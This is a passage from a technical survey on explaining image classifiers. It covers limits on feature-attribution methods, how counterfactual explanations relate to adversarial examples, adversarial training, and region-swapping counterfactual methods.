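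Interpreting attribution scores can be treated as a statistical test of how a model's output depends on one feature within some distance δ of its current value. One hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the rival hypothesis that it lowers the output. The reader must choose between them using only the attribution scores, at random if necessary. Specificity is the probability of keeping the original hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the rival is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

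A reader who ignores the scores and rejects the hypothesis with a fixed probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1, and this is what the theorem means by random guessing. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, it says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Completeness here means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild technical conditions.

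The theorem also assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, as a black image normally does. In addition, the class of possible models must include models that behave in either of the suspected ways near the original and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

The proof works by changing the model at feature values more than δ from the current value. Suppose there is a single feature with a current value of 1 and a reference value of 0, and δ is 0.2. Between 0.8 and 1.2, model A has f(t) = t, so its output rises with the feature, while model B has f(t) = 2 − t, so its output falls. Both output 1 at t = 1. We can choose both functions freely below 0.8, so we join each by a straight line to an output of 1 at t = 0. Then f(1) − f(0) is 0 for both models, so by completeness both scores are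 0.

The reader sees a score of 0 either way, so they reject the hypothesis with the same probability, p. The sensitivity is then at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality. The same argument works for any other score, since moving the output at t = 0 up or down gives either model any score we want. It also extends to models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of the other features doesn't affect this score. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for several features that change together, which is closer to what happens when someone edits an image.

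### The experiments

Trained networks might be better behaved than models constructed for a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested five attribution methods on eight standard datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone. The other three consisted of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The team trained ten networks on each dataset. Average accuracy was 99% on MNIST, 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

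For each network, the experiment used 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. It then tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether they could identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three simpler methods sometimes did much better: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for random variations of the input. On images, all five methods were close to guessing. The team suspects that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the gradient to remain a good guide to the effect of larger changes in the input.

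The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps than they may seem. Each feature was a single pixel, and the team sampled ten pixels per test. People rarely use a heat map to predict what would happen if one pixel were 10% brighter. In a large photograph the effect would usually be tiny, and even in these experiments, changes much smaller than 10% sometimes left the output exactly the same. The SHAP software also estimated its image scores by blocking out groups of pixels, which doesn't suit a test on single pixels very well. The experiments show that these scores are unreliable for predicting the effect of changing a pixel, but they don't measure how well the total score of a region, such as the eyes, predicts the effect of editing it.

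In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Kommiya Mothilal and Tan (2020) worked with tabular data and restricted which features a counterfactual search could change. On two of their three main datasets, searches that could not change the three features with the highest attribution scores found more counterfactuals than searches that could change only those three. In a hospital dataset with over 200 features, the kind of feature that seemed most important depended on the method. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, SHAP demographic features, and a counterfactual method triage information. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also reports that many common methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

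### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes the gradient can perfectly separate models that respond to a feature from models that barely do. The theorem also does not cover linear models, because they are too simple a class for the construction in the proof. The SHAP score of a feature in a linear model with independent features is w_i(x_i − m_i), where w_i is the feature's weight and m_i its average. Unless x_i equals m_i, anyone who knows the average can work out the weight from the score, and with it the effect of any change to the feature.

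The largest reservation is that the guarantee concerns the worst model in a class, and a reading of the score that fails for one peculiar network could still work for nearly all the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, in which a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the reference, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in between 25% and 50% of the models. For n = 2, the score is wrong at least 28.6% of the time, while always answering "the output falls" would be wrong 30.9% of the time. The score therefore adds almost nothing in this family, though the calculation is weak evidence about large image classifiers.

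They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose that ten pixels of an X-ray contain a watermark, and that the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects over 90% of the cases where such a shift is possible. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test a whole photograph this way. A counterfactual image is in effect one such run, using a change that somebody has a reason to ask about.

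### Replies and follow-ups

Later work has mostly extended the theorem rather than disputed it. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider attribution methods that are complete and linear and that give a score of zero to any feature the model ignores. They show that, for a smooth model, the scores must equal the gradient times the difference between the original and the reference, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder grows with the curvature of the model and the number of features. In the example of the animal's mouth, the gradient term is −4 and the remainder is +4, so the feature gets a score of zero despite its steep slope. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the bound is of little use unless the curvature is very small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the properties usually required of attribution methods too restrictive and keep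 only linearity in their own framework.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem arises even in very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, and recommends giving scores to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable from one model to another. The paper mistakenly describes the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both, and the theorem is about how little one can infer from such methods.

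In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that agree with a known prediction. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. If the model could be any differentiable function, neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative. Counterfactuals become informative if the model's output cannot change faster than some known rate, and gradients do if the slopes and the curvature are known to be small. SHAP scores are informative for decision trees that are known to be shallow. The paper deals with tabular data, but the researchers note a parallel in vision, where the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances are often readable.

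Günther and colleagues call current explanations of single decisions meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This seems right for an auditor who wants to know how a classifier behaves in general, but it is too harsh for someone who asked about one leaf. If the classifier outputs "healthy" for the leaf without spots, that is a fact about the classifier, even if it behaves erratically on other images.

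Fokkema (2023) proves that an attribution that always indicates how to change the output cannot also be robust, meaning that it changes only slightly when the input does. The result also covers counterfactual explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs "healthy" for values between 0 and 1 and "sick" outside that range. The shortest way to "sick" is down from 0.49 but up from 0.51, so two almost identical inputs get opposite explanations. One solution is to give a set of explanations instead of a single one.

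### When an attribution is the better choice

An attribution needs only the classifier and a reference, while a convincing counterfactual image of a cat or a retina usually requires a generator trained on similar pictures. Attributions are also quick to compute, since the gradient takes one backward pass through the network and Integrated Gradients takes a few hundred at most. They cover the whole image at once, including regions that nobody thought of editing. Heat maps are a sensible place to start for someone with ten thousand misclassified photographs who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the animals or the backgrounds.

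Shapley values also account for changes that have an effect only when made together. Testing one change at a time would have missed both of the segments that mattered together in the chest X-ray. With the OR classifier, Shapley values are positive for both the spots and the rot, although removing either one alone does not change the output.

Completeness is useful when the output is used as a number, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer might reasonably want the difference between their premium and a standard one broken down into parts that add up to it. People seldom ask for such a breakdown when a photograph is labelled "cat". If they ask why the label was not "dog", or what would happen without the collar, the collar's score can't replace running the classifier on a picture without it.

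One can use a heat map to choose what to edit in an image, then run the classifier on the edited image to see whether the edit changed its decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention a search like this that tries features in order of their importance scores. The scores affect only how long the search takes, because the search tests each counterfactual on the classifier.

### Joining the two

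Some researchers turn counterfactual images into attribution scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, start with an original image x and a counterfactual image x', which can come from any method. For each attribute a, such as smiling or wearing glasses, they train a separate predictor g_a. The attribute's score is

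φ_a = (g_a(x') − g_a(x)) / (range of a),

where the range is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute. If the predicted probability of a smile rises from 0.1 to 0.9, smiling gets a score of 0.8. The team tried the approach on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes. Adding up the scores over many images gives a summary of the classifier as a whole, with no need for anyone to look through hundreds of pairs of pictures.

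The method can score only labelled attributes. A more serious problem is that the scores measure what changed in the picture, which may differ from what changed the output. If the generator adds a smile and also lightens the hair, both attributes get high scores, even if the classifier ignores hair. Separating them would require undoing each change in turn and running the classifier again. CLEAR Image, the method that copies segments of a healthy-looking X-ray into the original, had earlier fitted an equation with a weight for each segment, and those weights describe the classifier's response. Goldwasser and Hooker nevertheless believe that nobody had put importance scores on image counterfactuals before them.

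In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use a counterfactual image as the reference for Integrated Gradients. They argue against the usual black reference because it makes the factor x_i − r_i zero wherever the original is black, so those pixels always get a score of zero. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, dark areas can mean that a normal contraction is missing, which may be the sign of disease. A generated healthy version of the same recording differs from the original in just those areas, so using it as the reference allows them to get nonzero scores.

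The team tested this on pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans in which the diseased regions had been marked. With a black reference, 85%, 92% and 65% of the total attribution fell outside the marked regions, respectively. With healthy versions from one of their two generators as the reference, the figures were 72%, 88% and 61%. Using the plain difference between the original and the healthy version as a heat map put 87%, 97% and 89% outside. A generator tends to make small changes all over an image, and Integrated Gradients gives little weight to those that the classifier doesn't respond to. This is an advantage over comparing the two pictures by eye, but it requires generating a healthy version of every image.

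However, the marked regions show where the disease is, and the classifier may have relied on other parts of the image. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this when they kept only the scores inside the marked regions and replaced pixels in order of importance. If the classifier had relied on those pixels, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. The team could not tell whether the classifiers were using other parts of the images or whether replacing pixels had made the images too unnatural to judge. The improvement therefore shows that the maps are more medically plausible, but leaves open how faithful they are to the classifier.

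A counterfactual reference can also partly solve the problem in the OR and AND example by giving the two classifiers different scores. The smallest change that flips the AND classifier removes one attribute. With that image as the reference, the removed attribute gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0. The OR classifier flips only when both attributes are removed, so its scores are still 0.5 and 0.5. To interpret the scores, though, one also has to see the reference image, which already provides the counterfactual explanation.

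## Why the smallest pixel change does not explain

The most direct way to produce a counterfactual image is to search all possible pixel arrays for the one nearest to the original that gets the target output. With an ordinary image classifier, this search nearly always succeeds, and the result is usually an adversarial example that looks exactly like the original. Researchers were producing adversarial examples this way in 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions.

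### One search with two names

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) write the definitions of a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example as optimisation problems and find that they are the same. The first paper on adversarial examples used Euclidean distance, while Wachter and colleagues preferred a rescaled sum of absolute changes, but the rest of the computation is identical.

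The earlier two-feature classifier, with the score 3a + b − 5, makes a good test. DeepFool, a well-known method of attack, moves an input x by

−f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

where w is the gradient of the score and ‖w‖² is the sum of its squared entries. At x = (1, 1) the score is −1, w is (3, 1) and ‖w‖² is 10, so the attack adds (0.3, 0.1) and arrives at (1.3, 1.1). That is the same boundary point that the search for an explanation found with the Euclidean distance.

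In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied how far apart counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can be. If the score is linear near the input, Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool both move the input along the score's weight vector w and differ only in how far they move it. The researchers derived upper limits on this gap. The limits shrink as the original score gets closer to the target score, and with suitable settings the gap is zero.

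They then compared the methods on tables of income, bail and credit data. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Explanation methods and attacks of the same type scored between 0.90 and 1.00, including when both searched a generator's latent space to keep their results realistic. Agreement fell as low as 0.63 when one method used a generator and the other did not. The choice of search therefore mattered more than whether a method was designed to explain or to attack. They tested no images, and the limits assume a locally linear score.

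### The arithmetic of an invisible change

Suppose a classifier computes the dog logit minus the cat logit as a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The values run from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Now raise every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every value with a negative weight by 0.01. Each of these changes pushes the score towards "dog", and together they shift it by

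150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15.

If the score starts at −7.5, it ends at about +7.5, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.9994 to 0.0006. Yet no colour value changes by more than about 2.5 of its 256 levels, which nobody would notice.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If there are n inputs and the average weight has size m, changing each input by ε shifts the score by εmn. Adding pixels increases the shift without making the change to any one pixel more visible. With only ten inputs, the same weights and change would shift the score by 0.001.

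The values have to move in the right directions, though. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01 and each value moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.04. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely changes a classifier's label from cat to dog.

Changing a patch of 1,000 pixels by half the colour range would shift the score by the same 15, provided that every weight in the patch had a size of 0.01 and every change moved the score in the right direction. But the Euclidean distance from the original would be about 27 for this visible edit, compared with 3.9 for the invisible change, so a search for the nearest image would select the invisible one.

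Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits, and 99% after they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction. People can still read digits altered this much. Because the classifier is linear, the pattern of shifts follows directly from its weights, but a person looking at the pattern would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

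Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about why they have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues think the networks are still too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this, finding that the networks' output changed slope more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The calculation above shows how tiny changes can add up, but it may not fully explain the weakness of any particular network.

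### Unsuitable distances and impossible images

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why it fails as an explanation. First, the usual attacks measure distance in a way that favours small changes to many variables, when a person needs large changes to a few. Second, the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. The team concluded that counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers understood that space better.

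The calculation above supports the complaint about distance, since minimising the Euclidean distance did lead to the invisible change. But minimising the summed absolute distance would not have produced an explanation either, because the colour values with the largest weights may be scattered anywhere in the picture.

Browne and Swift answer this complaint by arguing that changing only a few things is not enough to explain a decision. They cite *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, in which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a classifier's output by altering a single pixel. The attack needs only the classifier's probabilities. It starts with 400 candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones and keeps those that work better.

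A search for the smallest pixel change might show that the classifier would have labelled a photograph of a ship "car" if one pixel near the top had been yellow. This change is as sparse as possible and easy to see and describe, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the classifier labelled the photograph "ship".

Browne and Swift overstate the result when they write that changing one pixel is enough in most cases. Su and colleagues succeeded on 68% of images from a noisy version of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, but on only 23% to 35% of images from the original version, depending on the network, and on 16% of larger photographs from ImageNet. However, the argument depends only on there being some such cases, and these results include many.

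Browne and Swift reply that adversarial images can't be impossible, because they still work after someone prints them and photographs the printout with a cheap camera. They grant that such a pattern would hardly ever arise by chance. This leaves the weaker claim that adversarial images are very unlike the photographs the classifier normally receives. But a rare image can still be a good explanation. A cat with a pineapple on its head is rare too, and learning that the pineapple changes the output would be informative.

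### Changes that mean something

Browne and Swift conclude that a change explains a decision only when the changed quantities mean something to people, as income does and the redness of one pixel does not. An explanation can also discredit the decision, as it does when a hiring system would have accepted a rejected candidate if they had been of another race.

One proposal for images is to look for meaning in the network's hidden units. In an invented example, a photograph is labelled "building" and a unit that responds to hubcaps has a value of 0.32. Had the value been 0.87, the label would have been "car". But many units have no such clear meaning. Other researchers found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

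In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) objects that a change to a meaningful variable can still be an attack. For example, a loan applicant might get a loan by falsely reporting two more pets, and the number of pets is a meaningful variable. Conversely, some methods produce meaningful counterfactual images without interpreting any hidden units.

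These examples show that we cannot separate explanations from attacks by whether the input variables have meaning. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the change as a whole must mean something. Widening a cat's pupils alters many colour values that mean nothing individually, but a viewer sees a single change. The pet example is an explanation because it tells the applicant that the lender's software counts pets, though the same change can also be an attack. Some requirement that the change be meaningful to people seems unavoidable, but what makes it meaningful is a separate question.

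### Whether the new output is wrong

Freiesleben's own distinction between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples depends mainly on the true label. A perfect classifier, which labels every image correctly, cannot be fooled and so has no adversarial examples. One can still ask what would have turned a handwritten 3 into a 9, and the answer will be an image that really looks like a 9. The two concepts must therefore differ, even if the same search finds both.

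Under Freiesleben's definitions, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A less important difference is that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Suppose two altered loan applications would both succeed, and the second makes the same changes as the first but also changes the applicant's gender. An attacker could use either, but showing the applicant the second would wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

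This is a good definition of an attack, but it doesn't identify which images explain a decision. The healthy leaf on a dark table is also misclassified when it gets the output "sick", yet it explains the decision very well because it reveals the shortcut. Freiesleben accepts that misclassified counterfactuals are useful for finding faults. A tiny pixel change and a change of table can both lead to a wrong label, and the important difference is that a person can see only the change of table.

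Freiesleben also explains why the search so often finds a misclassified input when the inputs are images. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of pixel arrays, and photographs of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

### True but unintelligible

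One could object that an adversarial example does explain the decision and that people just don't like the explanation. The counterfactual is true, since the classifier would have output "dog" if the input had been x'. It may also reveal something about how the classifier works.

The best evidence for this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each training photograph almost invisibly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", so to a person the new collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It did well, even though the almost invisible changes were the only useful link between its training photographs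 and their labels.

The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features. They predict the label, but a small, deliberate change to the image can make them indicate a wrong one. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears or tails over such patterns. The researchers accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

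The objection is correct that an adversarial example gives a true counterfactual. The example may also reflect the features the classifier relies on more accurately than an edit to the pupils does, and it is useful to someone who wants to know how easily the label changes. But a counterfactual explanation also has to be intelligible, and a person who compares the two pictures cannot tell what changed. They therefore can't use the example to predict the output for another photograph or to judge whether the classification had a sensible basis.

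A method that allows only meaningful changes may explain a decision in terms of pupils, but that explanation leaves out any patterns the classifier also relies on that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation method can solve this problem alone, because whether an explanation can be both faithful and readable depends on how the model was trained.

### Classifiers that resist small changes

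One remedy is to change the classifier. In adversarial training, each step first looks for the small change δ that does the most damage and then adjusts the network to withstand it. The training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y),

where L measures the error and the maximum is over all changes up to a set size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits in a similar way. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

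Invisible changes seldom flip a robust classifier's decision, so the search for a counterfactual has to make larger changes, which often make the image look more like the target class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the features robust classifiers learn tend to agree better with human perception than those standard classifiers learn. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a related kind of network, whose output cannot change by more than its input does. Following the gradient of one such network turned a handwritten 0 into a 5, and the same approach produced portraits with closed mouths or blonde hair.

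*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients look meaningful in moderately robust models, but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. On small ImageNet pictures, excessive robustness made both the gradients and the accuracy worse.

The loss of accuracy is a problem even at useful levels of robustness. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in a simple setting, and they point to similar results in more complex ones. The owner of an accurate classifier may therefore be unwilling to replace it with a robust one. Someone could still train a robust version just to produce explanations, but the explanations would describe that version. The robust version may ignore patterns that the classifier in use relies on, so a counterfactual image made with it may not change the output of the classifier in use.

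When Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used an ordinary classifier to guide a generator in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the pictures hardly changed. An almost unaltered ladybug got a probability of 0.99 for "weevil". They therefore added a robust classifier and followed its gradient, but only within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain. Since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, a small step in this direction raises the target score by at least 87% as much as a step of the same length along the ordinary classifier's gradient. The new picture showed a recognisable weevil and also scored 0.99.

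This seems a reasonable use of a robust classifier, because the final image must still change the original classifier's output. However, the second classifier also influences which features the explanation shows. The weevil's visible features are enough to change the output, but they may not be the ones the original classifier relies on most.

### Realistic images can exploit quirks too

Several studies had shown by 2019 that adversarial examples occur among realistic images as well as outside the space of real images. A good generator is therefore not enough to avoid them. In 2025, Bender and colleagues showed how much this affects methods designed to produce explanations.

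Suppose a classifier outputs "smiling" when the curve of the mouth, measured from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. Because of a quirk in training, it also outputs "smiling" between 0.30 and 0.31. For a face with a curve of 0.28, the nearest realistic image classified as "smiling" has a curve of 0.30. The image is flawless and the counterfactual is true, but a viewer would probably conclude that a slightly bigger smile is enough, even though the output at 0.35 is "not smiling" again.

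Bender and colleagues looked for such quirks by training a copy of each classifier from different starting weights and checking whether the counterfactual images also flipped the copy's decision. They tested three earlier methods that use generators to keep the images realistic. For a classifier of smiles in ordinary portraits, 78% to 98% of the images that flipped the classifier's decision also flipped the copy's, depending on the method. They then added a copyright tag to the portraits so that it became a misleading sign of smiling. For a classifier trained on these portraits, the figures for the three methods were only 12%, 15% and 56%.

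Realism still helps flips carry over to the copy. In a test on artificial pictures of squares, removing the generator from the team's method cut the share of flips that worked on the copy from 96% to 41%. The method also smooths out the classifier's local quirks during the search. A flip that fails on the copy still shows how the original classifier treats that one image, but it is a poor guide to how that classifier treats smiles in general.

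Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree with Browne and Swift that realism cannot separate explanations from adversarial examples, but they think a better distance measure can. They measure the distance between two images by how much the internal features of a robust network differ between them, though the classifier they explain is an ordinary one. The search starts with a chain of generated images that leads from the original to a real example of the target class. It adjusts the chain so that each image differs as little as possible from the next in those features. Then it repeatedly shortens the chain by moving the far end closer to the original, while keeping the classifier's output for that end at the target class. On three image datasets, this worked better than earlier searches in latent space.

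Freiesleben had doubted that a better distance would be enough. An adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so any distance that matches human perception should count it as very close. That objection seems to apply to the new distance too. The method probably works partly because its search starts from a real image of a dog and works backwards, which makes it less likely to stop at an image of a cat with invisible noise.

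## What makes a difference easy to explain

A change can be meaningful to people without explaining a decision, such as replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Judging whether a difference is easy to explain therefore requires testable criteria.

*Explaining in Style* proposes two criteria for the changes. Coherence means that an edit alters the same visible property in every image. If one edit widens the pupils of some cats and shortens the ears of others, people will struggle to work out what it represents. Distinctness means that different edits alter different properties. Three more criteria follow from earlier failures. The change must be visible, unlike an adversarial pattern. It should involve few attributes, unlike replacing a cat with a dog. And people should be able to describe it in a few words so that they can pass the explanation on.

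| Criterion | A way to test it | A change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Ask people to point out the difference | An adversarial pattern |
| Few attributes | Count the attributes that differ | A photograph of another animal |
| Coherent | Show the edit on some images and ask people to recognise it on another | Wider pupils in one cat, shorter ears in the next |
| Distinct | Ask people to tell two edits apart | Two edits that both open the mouth |
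| Nameable | Ask several people for a short description and compare their words | A faint shift in texture all over the fur |

An edit can meet all five criteria without affecting the output. For example, adding a red collar to the cat would have no effect if the classifier ignored collars.

### Why a photograph of a dog is not enough

Suppose the cat and dog photographs differ in ten attributes. There are 1,023 ways to combine one or more of these changes, and classifying the dog photograph tests only the combination of all ten. Changing the pupils alone might have been enough to change the classifier's decision, or changing the ears and muzzle together. If the photographs differed in three attributes, there would be only seven combinations, few enough to test them all. If they differed only in the pupils, no other attribute could explain the change in the decision.

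Some early methods searched a dataset for the most similar example with a different class. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that this only works if the dataset contains a close enough example. A lender's records may well include two applicants who differ only in income, but a collection of photographs that includes a cat on a sofa is very unlikely to also include a dog with the same fur and pose on the same sofa.

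### Few attributes or the least distance

Changing few attributes can conflict with changing the image as little as possible. Bender and colleagues imagine a portrait on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Almost any small change will alter the output, so the nearest image with a different output may combine faint changes to unrelated pixels. They would rather change only the mouth, and change it decisively, even though the result is further from the original.

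The smallest edit that flips a classifier's output can be harder to explain than a larger one. Suppose we describe a portrait by four attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the curve of the mouth, the lightness of the hair, the warmth of the skin and the brightness of the background. One edit changes all four by 0.1, and another changes only the mouth, by 0.8. If both flip the output, a search for the least Euclidean distance will return the first, at a distance of 0.2 instead of 0.8. But describing that edit takes four statements, and a viewer might not notice any of the changes.

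Bender and colleagues measure sparsity in a way that reverses this preference:

sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change),

where the changes are the absolute differences in each attribute. The four faint changes score 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0, and the change to the mouth alone scores 1. An edit that changed the mouth by 0.8 and the other three attributes by 0.1 would score 0.875. When the team applied the measure to a classifier of smiles, using 40 attributes of celebrity portraits, the four methods they compared averaged between 71% and 79%. So the other 39 attributes typically moved about a quarter as far as the one that moved most.

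The measure is a ratio, so it ignores the size of the edit. Changing only the mouth, by 0.001, also scores 1, although nobody could see the difference. The score also misses any change outside the 40 labelled attributes, because the attribute values come from a separate network that recognises only those. The measure therefore tests one criterion and needs to be used with a separate test of whether the change is visible.

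Delaney and colleagues found evidence that people also prefer larger changes. In two studies, they asked people to produce counterfactual versions of handwritten digits and doodles that a classifier had got wrong, then compared the results with the output of several algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' search for a small change. People made larger, meaningful edits instead of minimal ones, bringing the image closer to a typical example of the other class.

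This is good evidence against least distance as a model of how people explain. It is weaker evidence for changing few attributes, because making a digit look more typical may involve several changes at once. The participants also relied on what they knew about digits, so their edits show what people find convincing, which may differ from what the classifier responds to.

Using few attributes is a drawback when the original image is far from the decision boundary. Changing a confident "cat" to "dog" through the pupils alone might require pupils that no animal has, if it works at all. Changing a second or third attribute would then make the explanation longer but more believable. Bender and colleagues' portrait suits a single-attribute explanation because it starts on the decision boundary.

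### Swapping regions between photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) counts changes by image region. The method copies regions from a photograph of the other class into the original. Copying the whole photograph would change the classifier's output but explain nothing, so the method looks for the smallest number of regions that is enough to change the output.

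They divide the classifier into two parts. The first part turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each of which holds a list of numbers describing one area. The second part turns the grid into class probabilities. For their classifier of 200 bird species, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. If F is the grid for the original photograph and F' the grid for the other one, the edited grid is

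F* = (1 − a) ∘ F + a ∘ PF'.

Here, a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. P rearranges the cells of the other grid, so that a beak near the top of one photograph can replace a beak in the middle of the other. The aim is to make the classifier output the other species with as few 1s in a as possible.

There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps but about 2.8 million pairs of swaps, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Goyal and colleagues instead try every single swap, keep the one that most increases the probability of the other species, and repeat with the remaining cells until the prediction changes. A faster version allows fractional values in a and P and improves them by following the gradient. On the bird images, it found the same solution as the swap-by-swap search in about 80% of cases.

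Handwritten digits took an average of 2.67 swaps, and Sanskrit characters took 1.46. Birds took 7.4 when the alternative species was random and 5.3 when it was similar. The choice of alternative also affected which part of the original mattered most. The best cell stayed the same 78% of the time with another photograph of the same alternative species, but only 42% of the time with a different species. This is expected of a contrastive explanation, since a bird may differ from one species in its beak and from another in its wings.

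When the method works well, it highlights a beak in each photograph, and the viewer can see that the second beak would have changed the classifier's decision. The team used such pairs to teach people to tell species apart. But the composites are often unrealistic. In one, a bird's long legs replace another bird's head. In a second, the new neck has a suitable colour but doesn't line up with the body. The swapped cells lay near the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time.

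A less visible weakness is that the swaps take place inside the network. The classifier's output is for the edited grid, and the team made the composite picture afterwards as an illustration. The result therefore shows only that the output would have been different if certain internal values had been different. There may be no photograph that produces exactly those values. Running the classifier on the composite would test a claim about an image, but the visible seams might affect the output.

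Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, deal with the mismatched body parts. A second network, trained without class labels, estimates how likely two cells are to show the same part. They choose the swap that maximises

log(probability of the other species) + 0.4 × log(probability that the parts match).

Suppose swapping a head for a wing would raise the probability of the other species to 0.40 but has a match probability of 0.01, while swapping a beak for a beak would raise it to only 0.30 but has a match probability of 0.5. The totals are −2.76 and −1.48, so the method chooses the beak swap. The classifier's own features were unreliable for matching parts, because training it to separate species had often made the features of their corresponding parts less similar.

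The method also draws on several photographs of the other species, which gives it more suitable parts to choose from. To save time, it discards the 90% of possible swaps that match worst before running the classifier on the rest. Vandenhende and colleagues report that the explanations were 27% more consistent in the parts they swapped, and that the search was about ten times as fast. They also describe the regions in words. For a sacred kingfisher and a stork-billed kingfisher, the swap changes the colours of the beak and forehead, and the text indicates that the beak's colour mattered most.

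The second network affects which flips people see but not the classifier's output for a given swap, so each flip shown is a real change in the classifier's decision. If the classifier responded to a head where a wing should be, the matching rule would tend to hide this. That is reasonable when explaining a bird to a beginner, but someone looking for faults in the classifier should also run the search without the rule.

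### Learning the attributes

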